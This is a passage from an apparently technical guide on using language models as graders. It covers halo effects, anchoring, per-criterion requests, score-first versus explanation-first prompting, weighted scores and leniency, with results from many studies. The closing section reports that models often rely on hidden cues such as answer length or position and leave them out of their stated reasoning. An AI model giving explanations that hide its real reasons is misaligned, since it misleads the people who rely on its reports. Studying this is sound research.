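Only Judge A shows a halo effect. The residual correlation between accuracy and depth scores is 1 for Judge A and 0 for Judge B. The raw correlations don't distinguish the two judges, because they are nearly the same, at 1.00 for Judge A and 0.99 for Judge B.

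The method misses a halo effect that all the judges share. If every judge overrates the accuracy of fluent answers, the estimate of those answers' overall quality also rises, so little of the error is left in the residuals.

### An audit of essay judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured residual halo in an audit whose hypotheses and analysis were preregistered (fixed before data collection). Twelve model judges from four providers scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. They scored each essay three times on the exam's five criteria, giving all five scores in one response without an explanation.

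The mean residual correlation was 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Sunkavalli computed the same statistic for trained human raters on two sets of English-language school essays. It was 0.00 to 0.07 for one set, which is almost no halo, and 0.26 for the other, about the same as for the average model judge.

The humans and the models had scored different essays on different criteria, however. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven of the judges score the English essays on the criteria the human raters had used, and recomputed everything together. This reversed the result:

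| Essay set | Model judges, range | Model judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. But the human figures had risen from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, although the humans' scores had not changed, because the pool of raters that defined overall quality now held eleven models and only two people. When the people disagreed with the models about an essay as a whole, the calculation probably counted the disagreement as human halo. Sunkavalli treats the comparison with humans as unresolved and warns against comparing residual correlations across studies that differ in their raters or criteria.

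The audit is also limited because it used school essays, whose criteria concern things such as grammar and argument more than factual accuracy. It is good evidence that model judges have some residual halo, but it doesn't measure the halo between scores for the accuracy and depth of a chatbot's answer.

### Earlier scores as anchors

One possible source of halo arises only when a judge gives all its scores in one response. A language model generates each word from the text so far, so the accuracy score is already part of the input when the judge writes the depth score. The earlier number may then influence the later judgment, an effect called anchoring.

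Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one response. Its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. Part of this gap arises because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and scores that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with other scores.

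A second experiment is better evidence of anchoring because it changed only the order of the criteria. The correlation between GPT-3.5's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when GPT-3.5 scored coherence first, 0.391 when it scored it second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. Scoring other criteria first therefore lowered the correlation by about 10% at most.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier score in the prompt changes a judge's grade. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included a note that described the text as a revision and gave a prior score, which was a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. For Claude,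 the share of scores reaching the pass mark of 4 fell by 22 percentage points. In a follow-up on one model and task, neither a warning to disregard the note nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect.

This is only indirect evidence about rubrics, because the prior score was for an earlier attempt, not another criterion. The prompt also added an attempt number, so the drop is not due to the score alone. The texts were the same in every condition and of moderate to good quality, so the size of the shift was unjustified, even though a human teacher might reasonably look harder for faults after hearing that a previous draft had failed.

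### One request per criterion

The usual remedy is to send a separate request for each criterion, as HealthBench does, so that the judge can't see its other scores and anchor on them. But the judge still reads the whole answer each time, so a fault that belongs under one criterion can lower the score on another.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested whether judges score criteria independently when each request covers only one criterion. They damaged each of 1,000 good texts in 18 ways, each designed to affect some criteria and leave others unchanged. In one summary, Josh wants a tablet and Brian tells him that other brands are better than Apple. A damaged version says Brian called Apple the best brand, which misstates what he said but is just as fluent.

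Conflicting facts of this kind lowered GPT-3.5's scores for non-contradiction by 3.68 points on average, as they should, but they also lowered its fluency scores by 2.80. Its scores for informativeness, the criterion closest to depth, fell by 2.52 points when a fact was wrong but by only 0.11 when a whole sentence was missing, so in this test they mostly measured accuracy.

GPT-4 was better at detecting faults but even worse at ignoring those that fell under another criterion. Telling GPT-3.5 to rely only on the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. The same pattern appeared when Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, which suggests that the judges were penalizing errors in general and not simply misreading the definitions.

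These are old models, but newer ones have a similar weakness. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, tested ten judges, including GPT-5.4 Mini, on summaries, stories and conversations. For each criterion, such as relevance, they divided the texts into two groups, depending on whether the human relevance score was close to the human scores on the other criteria or far from them. A judge that assesses relevance alone should match the human relevance scores equally well in both groups. A judge influenced by the other criteria will do worse in the second group, where the scores differ more.

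Every judge did significantly worse in the second group on at least one criterion. GPT-5.4 Mini had the best overall result. Its correlation with human scores differed between the groups by 0.20 on news summaries, where the gap was significant for all four criteria, and by 0.09 on conversations, where it was significant for one of four. Larger models were not consistently better.

A text may also land in the second group because a human mis-scored it, which would lower the correlation for any judge. Li and Chaturvedi found that human raters agreed with one another about equally in both groups, which makes this explanation less likely, and that a judge that only checked each claim against the source, and so had little reason to react to style, showed no significant gap.

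Li and Chaturvedi then compared several remedies. The table shows the average gap over four datasets, and a smaller gap is better.

| Judge | One criterion per request | All criteria in one request | One per request, told to ignore the others | One per request, stray remarks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.183 | 0.189 | 0.186 | 0.164 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.161 | 0.152 | 0.163 | 0.142 |
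| Qwen3 32B | 0.164 | 0.205 | 0.161 | 0.139 |

Separate requests clearly helped only Qwen, and the instruction to ignore other criteria made almost no difference. The last column shows a method in which the judge writes its reasons, and the same model then deletes remarks that belong to other criteria, such as a complaint about disjointed writing in an assessment of relevance. The judge then scores the answer again from the edited reasons. This narrowed the gap for all three judges, though most of it remained.

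Sunkavalli got a better result from separate requests. In an exploratory test on 125 essays, scoring each criterion in its own request cut the median residual correlation of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. The results may differ because the two studies use different measures, or because Sunkavalli's judges wrote only numbers, so each score came right after the previous one, while Li and Chaturvedi's judges wrote an analysis before scoring.

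Some newer judges may separate criteria fairly well. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) treats a judge's scores on two criteria as if they came from two raters and measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means chance agreement. The average over all pairs of four criteria was 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5. This is about as low as for experts and far lower than for crowd workers, who gave nearly the same score on all four criteria. But alpha also falls when a judge scores one criterion more generously than another, even if the two scores rise and fall together. Experts' scores for coherence agreed with those for relevance, and their scores for consistency agreed with those for fluency. The judges grouped the criteria differently, so a judge can separate the criteria without separating them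 the way experts do.

Scoring ten criteria separately takes ten requests per answer, but Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that this costs far less than ten times as much as scoring them together, presumably because the judge has to write a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way. To compare three fast, low-priced judges with cheaper classifiers, they ran the judges in both modes on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of an answer and a criterion. The mode changed the figures but none of the main conclusions. They did not measure halo. Feuer and colleagues similarly found that scoring criteria in isolation changed the scores greatly but left the ranking of the models largely the same.

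A single request is probably enough for someone who only wants to rank models. Separate requests make more sense when the differences between criteria matter, for instance when a developer wants to know whether a model is weak in accuracy or depth. But separate requests don't guarantee independent scores, and they may make large omissions harder to notice.

### Reading a table of four scores

Suppose a table shows that a new model beats an old one by 0.4 points each on accuracy, relevance, depth and helpfulness. It is tempting to count this as four pieces of evidence. If the judge's errors on *k* criteria are equally large and correlate at *r*, averaging the scores reduces the error only as much as this number of independent scores would:

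*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If we take the essay judges' average residual correlation of 0.264 as a rough guide, four scores are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At the highest correlation, 0.49, they are equivalent to 1.6. Grading more answers does not solve this, because if the new model writes more fluently on every question, a halo effect can raise its accuracy score on every one.

Scores that move in opposite directions are more informative. If the new model gains on accuracy and loses on depth, by more than the noise in the scores, a halo effect is an unlikely explanation, because it would move both scores the same way. The real difference may even be larger than the table shows. By contrast, a score of 8.5 for accuracy and 7.0 for depth is weak evidence that the model is better at accuracy, since the judge may simply be stricter about depth.

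A halo can also hide a trade-off between accuracy and depth. Suppose a developer trains a model to leave out claims it cannot support, so its answers contain fewer errors but also less content. A judge that behaved like GPT-3.5 in Hu and colleagues' test would raise the depth score because there were fewer errors, and would hardly lower it for the missing content. The table would then show no loss of depth even if there was one. Before relying on the depth column, the developer could delete a useful paragraph from some answers and add a false claim to others. The depth score should fall mainly in the first group and the accuracy score mainly in the second.

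## How writing an explanation first changes the score

Under the MT-Bench prompt, the judge writes an explanation before its rating, and Prometheus likewise writes its feedback before its score. The order matters because each token (a word or part of a word) that the judge writes depends on the text before it, which is also why an earlier score can act as an anchor. A score that follows an explanation therefore depends on that explanation. If the judge gives the score first, the explanation cannot affect it, and the judge writes reasons that fit the number it has already given.

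The rich answer about winter explains the tilt of the Earth's axis well but ends with a false claim about the distance to the Sun. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of writing an explanation that praises the account of the tilt and misses the error, which leads to a score of 8, and a 30% chance of writing one that mentions the error, which leads to a 4. The judge writes only one explanation per run, so each run gives an 8 or a 4, although the average over many runs would be 6.8.

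In symbols, for an answer *x*, a score *s* and an explanation *e*,

*p*(*s* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*e* | *x*) × *p*(*s* | *x*, *e*)

where the sum runs over every explanation the judge could write. The first factor is the probability that the judge writes a given explanation, and the second is the probability of the score once that explanation is on the page. The overall distribution of scores is thus an average over explanations, and a judge that writes one explanation reports a score from one member of that average.

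A judge asked for the score first is not guaranteed to compute the whole average without writing anything out. If it detects the false claim only by going through the answer sentence by sentence, it might give an 8 almost every time when it has to start with the number. Scoring first and explaining first are different procedures with different score distributions, and only experiments can show which is better.

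### The likeliest score and the mean

At the point where the score is due, the judge model computes a probability for every possible number. Most graders throw these probabilities away and keep one number, often the likeliest. Suppose a judge scores two answers, X and Y, without explaining itself:

| Answer | Probability of 5 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 9 | Likeliest score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
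| X | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Y | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.8 |

The most likely score is 7 for both X and Y. But the remaining probability lies below 7 for X and above 7 for Y, so their means differ by 1.6 points. *TrustJudge* (2025) notes that many different distributions share the same most likely score, so keeping only that score discards the differences between them. The mean preserves more information, but not all of it. For example, a distribution with all its probability on 7 has the same mean as one split evenly between 5 and 9.

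The use of the mean in model grading goes back to Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, who had noticed two problems with ordinary scores. On some tasks a single number, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, took most of the probability, so the scores hardly varied. The models also printed whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which led to many ties. The remedy was to multiply each possible score by its probability and add up the results:

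score = Σ *p*(*s*) × *s*

The weighted average for X is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2. GPT-4's probabilities were unavailable at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues had it score each text 20 times and estimated the probability of each score from how often it appeared.

Liu, Iter and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of news summaries using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the texts. Weighting the scores raised the average correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. On Kendall's tau, another rank measure, GPT-4's unweighted scores did better than its weighted ones, at 0.446 against 0.418. The researchers attribute this to the many ties among whole-number scores, which they believe inflated the unweighted figure.

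G-Eval uses "chain-of-thought" to mean a list of grading instructions, such as to read the article and identify its key points. The term usually refers to reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In G-Eval, the model writes the list from the definition of the criterion, without seeing the summary to be graded. The list then goes into the grading prompt, which ends with a form for "scores ONLY". Because the judge never explains its score for a summary, its probabilities still reflect whatever uncertainty it has about that summary. Leaving out the instructions lowered GPT-4's correlation from 0.514 to 0.500.

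*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still uses the weighted score. GPT-4o grades answers from 0 to 100, and a 60% probability of 30 with a 40% probability of 40 gives a score of 34.

### What an explanation does to the spread

Suppose the judge writes an explanation before it scores X and Y, and says of both answers that the argument is sound but ordinary. A score of 7 is then almost certain for each, so both means are about 7. The explanation has removed the spread of probability across scores, so the mean no longer distinguishes X from Y.

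Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) showed this in practice by testing four judge models on two datasets, with and without an explanation before the verdict, and comparing the mean score with the most likely score. When GPT-4o scored single answers, their measure of the spread of its scores fell from 0.103 without an explanation to 0.039 with one. The mean and the most likely score were therefore often nearly the same after an explanation.

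When Wang, Zhang and Choi used the mean, scoring worked better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. One of their datasets was RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, so a grader is right when it scores that answer higher. Leaving out the explanation raised accuracy there by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the mean, but only 1.4 with the most likely score. Most of the benefit therefore depended on using the whole distribution, as the example of X and Y would suggest. The most likely score also produced more ties than any other method they tried. The 1.4-point gain is harder to explain by lost spread, and suggests that some explanations led to worse scores.

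Within these averages, the small models gained a lot from dropping the explanation, and GPT-4o gained little. One plausible reason is that small models write worse explanations, with mistakes that then influence the score. In pairwise ranking, explanations improved the verdict in most of the results. Perhaps a judge has to write down where two answers differ before it can weigh the differences, but the experiment did not test this. The evidence for scoring without an explanation is therefore strongest for a weak judge that grades one answer at a time and whose probabilities the developer can read. Whether explanations make grades more accurate in general is a separate question, and studies disagree on it. Even within *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judges, explanations helped when the judge assessed all criteria in one request and hurt when it assessed them separately.

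#### Averaging over several explanations

A narrow spread after one explanation does not mean that the judge would give the same score again. Part of the uncertainty may have moved from the score to the choice of explanation. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, splits accordingly:

total variance = average variance after an explanation + variance between the mean scores of different explanations

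For answer X, the total variance is 0.4 × 1.2² + 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.96. Suppose that 60% of the possible explanations make a 7 certain and the other 40% make a 5 certain. The first term, the variance that remains after an explanation is written, is then 0, and the second, the variance between explanations, is 0.96. A program that reads the probabilities after one explanation will find no uncertainty, although a second explanation might well have produced a different score.

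The judge can recover this uncertainty by writing several explanations and averaging the scores. Suppose explanations of Y also lead to a 7 in 60% of cases, but to a 9 in the other 40%. A judge that always writes its most likely explanation may give X and Y a 7 every time. If it instead draws one explanation at random for each answer, the scores tie 36% of the time and Y scores higher the other 64%. With five explanations for each answer, the averages tie only 0.6% of the time.

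*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) tested this kind of averaging on a benchmark with a hand-written rubric and a reference answer for each task. It compared greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, with three ways of combining five randomly sampled verdicts. The figures are correlations with human scores.

| How the score arises | GPT-4o, explanation first | GPT-4o, no explanation | Llama 3.1 70B, explanation first |
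|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy verdict | 0.635 | 0.636 | 0.593 |
| Most common of five scores | 0.647 | 0.643 | 0.625 |
| Median of five | 0.648 | 0.651 | 0.624 |
| Mean of five | 0.666 | 0.664 | 0.641 |

The mean did best in every column. If the judge gives three 4s and two 5s, the mean is 4.4, while the median and the most common score are both 4. For GPT-4o, averaging made a larger difference than writing an explanation first, which hardly mattered on this benchmark.

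The gain from averaging is still modest, at about 0.03 for GPT-4o and 0.05 for Llama. GPT-4o had little variation to average out because its five scores for the same answer agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.908 with explanations and 0.912 without. Explanations made the scores more consistent mainly where the prompt gave less guidance. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed both the scoring criteria and the reference answer, alpha was 0.896 with explanations and 0.833 without. On a second benchmark, whose wrong answers exploit known biases of judges, alpha without a reference answer was 0.869 with explanations and 0.647 without. They report no human scores for that benchmark, so it is unclear whether the more consistent scores were also better.

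Several explanations also require several times as much output as one. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), asking for the score first and stopping there cut the judge's output from about 150 tokens to 10 per verdict, and the scores agreed better with human ones. Fifteen scores without explanations therefore take about as many tokens as one score with an explanation. If the developer can read the score probabilities directly, a single request is enough to get the mean.

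### Reading a verdict before the judge has written it

Reading the probabilities directly works only if the first token is a verdict. A judge told to answer "A" or "B" may begin with "Both responses" instead. A program that compares only the probabilities of "A" and "B" will still record a preference for whichever is higher.

In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) measured how often judges start their output with something other than a verdict. Three Qwen3 judges did so on 12% to 49% of answer pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini did so on less than 3%. When the program read a verdict from the first token anyway, the result was whichever answer came first in the prompt. This method therefore exaggerated the judges' preference for one position in every condition tested.

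On up to 5.5% of pairs, the judge began with one verdict letter and then reasoned its way to the other. A program that stops after the first token and a person who reads to the end would record opposite results for these pairs. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge leads with a verdict token. Measuring this takes one short computation per pair and no human labels. For a judge that often starts with something other than a verdict, averaging several complete verdicts is safer but takes more computation.

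The difference between the two orders is also less clear in models that produce hidden reasoning before they reply. Even if such a model prints its score before its explanation, the score already depends on that reasoning. Asking for the score first changes only the visible output, so getting a score without prior reasoning requires turning the reasoning off.

### Harsher or more lenient scores

An explanation can move the whole set of scores up or down, as well as narrow their spread. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, collected 25 sets of dialogues written by a language model, each with at least one problem, such as repetition or a contradiction. Four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated each set ten times on a scale from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), so a higher score is worse. The prompt asked for a score alone, a score followed by reasons, or reasons followed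 by a score. The table shows average scores from three of the models, with output in JSON, a standard format of labeled fields.

| Judge | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

The prompts in the last two columns differ only in whether the grade or the reasons come first. For the June version of GPT-4, putting the reasons first made the grade 2.08 points harsher, although the reasons were similar in both orders. The November version did not follow this pattern.

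In the first two columns, the judge writes the score before any reasons, so the reasons cannot influence it. Yet the November version of GPT-4 gave scores almost a full point lower when the prompt also asked for reasons. The request itself must have lowered the scores, since the prompt already contains the instruction to "point out the issues" before the judge writes anything. Comparing prompts with and without explanations therefore mixes the effect of asking for reasons with the effect of writing them first. Swapping the order of the score and the reasons is a cleaner test.

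The harsher scores may also depend on the rest of the prompt. Chen, Chu and Nakayama had told the judges to give more weight to the number of issues than to their impact. When they removed this and four other special rules and rescored one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the differences between the prompts shrank. This makes sense if the explanation works partly as a list, because a judge can follow a rule about the number of issues more easily after writing them down.

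No human scored the dialogues, so it is unclear whether 5.34 or 3.26 is closer to a fair grade. A very low score is suspicious because every set contained a problem, but the problems may have been minor.

Whether an explanation raises or lowers the score probably depends on what it argues. The best evidence comes from explanations that the judge did not write. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models decide whether answers to questions about images were correct. The image, question and answer stayed the same, but in some conditions another model supplied a short justification of the answer. With the justification, the judges rejected 29.7% of wrong answers on average, down from 42.4% without it. They also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%.

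The justifications made the judges more lenient without clearly changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy fell by less than two points, because the extra right answers they accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw a justification. An explanation taken from a different question made all 14 judges more inclined to reject answers, while generic text with no relevant content made them only slightly stricter.

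A judge's own explanation and an argument on behalf of the answer both come before the verdict and can influence it in the same way, though they are different kinds of text and the judges in this experiment also had to check images. If they do, a prompt that asks for faults should lower the grade and one that asks for merits should raise it, regardless of the answer's quality. The dialogue prompt asked about problems and produced harsher grades, which is consistent with this prediction but is only one case.

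The prompt still affects how lenient newer judges are. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models on marking answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect, with the true answer supplied. The paper defined leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Detailed prompts, the longest of which included a step-by-step procedure, cut leniency by 28.9 percentage points but hardly changed accuracy. Reducing hidden reasoning from medium to low affected neither leniency nor accuracy. That is some reason to expect explanations to have a smaller effect in these models, but a judge given the true answer has little to reason about. The study also did not vary the order of score and reasons, so its results do not show whether the two-point shift in GPT-4 would recur in a current model.

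A uniform shift in scores matters little to a developer who only wants to rank answers. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had two GPT-OSS models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems, averaging 64 verdicts per solution, and then repeated this with two other prompts. The prompts changed the overall level of the scores, but the rankings still correlated at more than 0.9. The shift matters much more when the developer uses a fixed pass mark. If a developer rejected any set of dialogues with a problem score above 5, the average set would pass when GPT-4 wrote the score first but fail when it wrote the reasons first.

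## When an explanation makes the grade more accurate

A score can become harsher or more lenient without becoming more accurate. To test whether explanations improve accuracy, researchers need to compare the grades with a standard, such as human ratings or answers they know to be wrong. They also have to isolate the effect of the explanation, because a prompt that asks for one often changes other things too.

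### An explanation or none

In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate news summaries and chatbot replies on four criteria each. They varied only how the prompt asked for the output. One version asked for only a number, and another asked for a rating on a scale without restricting the form of the reply. The other two asked for a score and an explanation, one with the score first and one with the explanation first. They averaged 20 sampled scores for each text. The table shows the correlation with human ratings, averaged over the four criteria.

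| Requested output | News summaries | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Unrestricted reply | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Explanation, then score | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Chiang and Lee advise always asking for an explanation. But on both datasets, more than half of the gain over asking for only a number remains when the model gives its score first, before the explanation could affect it. They suggest that a model that has to justify its score picks one that is easier to justify, and that such scores tend to be closer to human ones. This does not explain why GPT-3.5 also agreed better with people when its reply was unrestricted, since it still mostly returned a single number. Perhaps the wording of the number-only instruction suited the model badly.

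The result seems to conflict with Wang, Zhang and Choi's finding that their judges mostly scored single answers more accurately without an explanation. Part of the difference may be that averaging the scores that follow 20 explanations restores some of the spread that a single explanation removes.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, made a similar comparison with 13 newer judges, but their judges compared answers in pairs, and they used no human labels. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had every judge compare all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. Their main measure is the share of pairs where the two verdicts contradict each other. On the easy set, six models of unequal strength wrote the answers. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers were closer in quality. The table shows how often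 five of the judges contradicted themselves.

| Judge | Easy, explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explanation | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

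Without an explanation, 10 of the 13 judges contradicted themselves more often on the easy set, and 7 did so on the hard set. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need to explain themselves on hard comparisons, while some top models do as well or better without explaining. The results only partly fit this division, because GPT-4o-mini was among the least consistent judges on the hard set and still improved when it stopped explaining. DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a top model, improved the most on that set, but its consistency had been poor to begin with.

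A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. If a judge prefers A in one order and B in the other, one of its verdicts must be wrong, but a judge that always picked the longer answer would never contradict itself and would often be wrong. Feng and colleagues defend consistency as a stand-in for accuracy because the judges with fewer contradictions also made fewer errors on questions with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.89). That correlation compares different judges, so it doesn't show that a prompt that makes one judge more consistent also makes it more accurate. Zheng and colleagues had the same doubt in 2023, when adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%. They left the samples out of their standard prompt, partly because of this doubt and partly because of the cost.

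### Solving the question first

Some explanations contain work that the judge would otherwise skip. Zheng and colleagues tested reference-guided grading on ten mathematics questions, each answered by two weak models. GPT-4 graded each pair of answers in both orders, for 20 trials. With the default prompt, which already required an explanation, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 trials. That number fell to 6 when it was told to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it was given a reference solution that it had written in a separate request.

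GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when it saw them alone, but the answers it was grading misled it. The default prompt also required an explanation, so the drop from 14 to 6 shows the value of solving the problem first rather than explaining the verdict. Even then, GPT-4 often repeated the mistake in the answers it was grading. Having it solve the problem in a separate request prevents this, because it can't see those answers. The further drop from 6 to 3 is weak evidence, though, because chance could easily produce it in 20 trials on only ten questions.

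The Arena-Hard prompt applies the same idea by having the judge write its own answer before it assesses the others. But the judge can see the other answers as it writes, so it can still copy their errors.

An open question has no single solution for a judge to work out beforehand, but the judge can still set its criteria before grading. Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric per question and apply it to all 15 pairs of answers, which reduced contradictions by 16.1%. They believe that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next, depending on the answers.

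Answering a narrow question before a broad one can help in the same way. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested judges on explanations of why a system had refused a request. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's income is too low and a form is missing. An explanation that mentions only the form is true, but submitting it will not get the applicant the loan. When judges rated whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings hardly distinguished useful advice from useless advice.

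One judge, Luna, did far better when asked whether changing the stated facts would get the request approved, rating a useful explanation above a useless one 97% of the time (counting ties as half). When rating overall quality, Luna ranked the useful explanation higher 94% of the time if it had answered the narrower questions first in the same prompt, and 89% of the time if overall quality was the only question. An earlier rating can therefore improve a later one that depends on it, though it can also be a harmful anchor.

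### Verdict before or after the explanation

The cleanest way to test the explanation's influence is to keep it but change its position. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* with two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, which checked answers to medical and scientific questions against rubrics specific to each question. They turned the verdicts into scores with the same division that HealthBench uses, then used the scores to train two small models. In training, each model wrote eight answers to each question and learned from the differences between their scores. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained models on HealthBench and three other test sets. Two judges, two trained models and four test sets give 16 results for each way of grading.

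Giving the verdict before the explanation produced the best trained model in 12 of the 16 results, including two ties. Nearly all of this advantage came from the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B. With that judge, verdict first was best or tied for best in all eight results, and the trained models scored 0.018 higher on average, on a 0-to-1 scale, than with the explanation first. With GPT-OSS-20B, verdict first was best in four of eight results, and the average difference was under 0.001. Many individual gaps were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

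Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a judge and a trained model that each had 7 billion parameters. Putting the verdict first did better on three of the four test sets, by at most 0.009, and worse on the fourth, by 0.035. On average, putting the explanation first did slightly better.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then reach the wrong verdict because of it. Feng and colleagues recorded a similar case when three copies of a model debated which of two answers was better. The first copy wrongly claimed that nothing links the Chicxulub meteorite impact to tektites, a kind of natural glass. The other two accepted the claim, and the debate ended with the wrong winner.

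However, a mistaken explanation can account for only part of the 0.018. With the smaller judge, a verdict followed by an explanation also beat a verdict with no explanation, by 0.010 on average. The judge had written no explanation before the verdict in either case, so the request for an explanation seems to have changed the verdict, as in Chiang and Lee's experiment.

#### Accurate verdicts and useful ones

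Zhang and colleagues also checked the verdicts against the majority view of three stronger models, which they treated as correct. Giving the verdict first was the most accurate order in five of eight settings. It also made the judges more generous, so they gave more credit, both deserved and undeserved. Chen, Chu and Nakayama found a shift in the same direction for the June version of GPT-4. However, the comparison involves no human judgment, and one of the three labeling models also graded the trained models at the end.

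More accurate verdicts did not always produce better models. When GPT-OSS-20B rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no, its measured accuracy fell in all four settings, yet the trained models did better in seven of eight results. Ratings probably helped because they produce fewer ties, and the model learns nothing from a question when all eight of its answers get the same score. The two accuracy figures are not quite comparable, because a rating that narrowly misses the reference gets partial credit, while a wrong yes or no gets none.

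Ties don't fully explain how well the trained models perform either. In one medical run with yes/no verdicts, GPT-OSS-20B gave equal scores to 69% of the pairs of answers when it gave no explanation, compared with 35% when it explained first. The two trained models still performed almost equally well.

The third comparison set one request per criterion against one request for the whole rubric. Grading everything at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made Qwen2.5-3B more lenient, especially on criteria in the first part and middle of the list. Training with separate requests produced the better model in 10 of 16 results.

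The better agreement with people in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* is weak evidence for putting the score first, because the paper gives no figures for the other order and its judge, OLMo2-32B, only rated short fragments of text from 0 to 2. In Chiang and Lee's results, the explanation-first order had the higher correlation on seven of eight criteria, although they did not consider either order clearly better. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. Checking whether an answer mentions a particular drug takes little reasoning, so explaining first helps little and can introduce mistakes, whereas judging the coherence of a summary may take more thought.

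### Whether the explanation is the real reason

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the real reasons for the verdict, which is different from being faithful to a source. For example, an explanation is unfaithful if the judge marks an answer down because it is short but writes that it lacks depth.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a model checked how well each explanation supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, it rated explanations written after the verdict as better support than those written before it. A good fit between explanation and verdict is therefore no evidence that the explanation led to the verdict.

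An explanation written before the verdict can influence it, but may still leave out what mattered most. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a study of how judges rationalize their verdicts on summaries, recounts earlier findings about language models in general. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often use hidden cues in a prompt to reach an answer and omit them from their reasoning. Later work found that reasoning models also seldom mention hints that clearly changed their answers. For a judge, such a cue could be the length of an answer or its position in the prompt.

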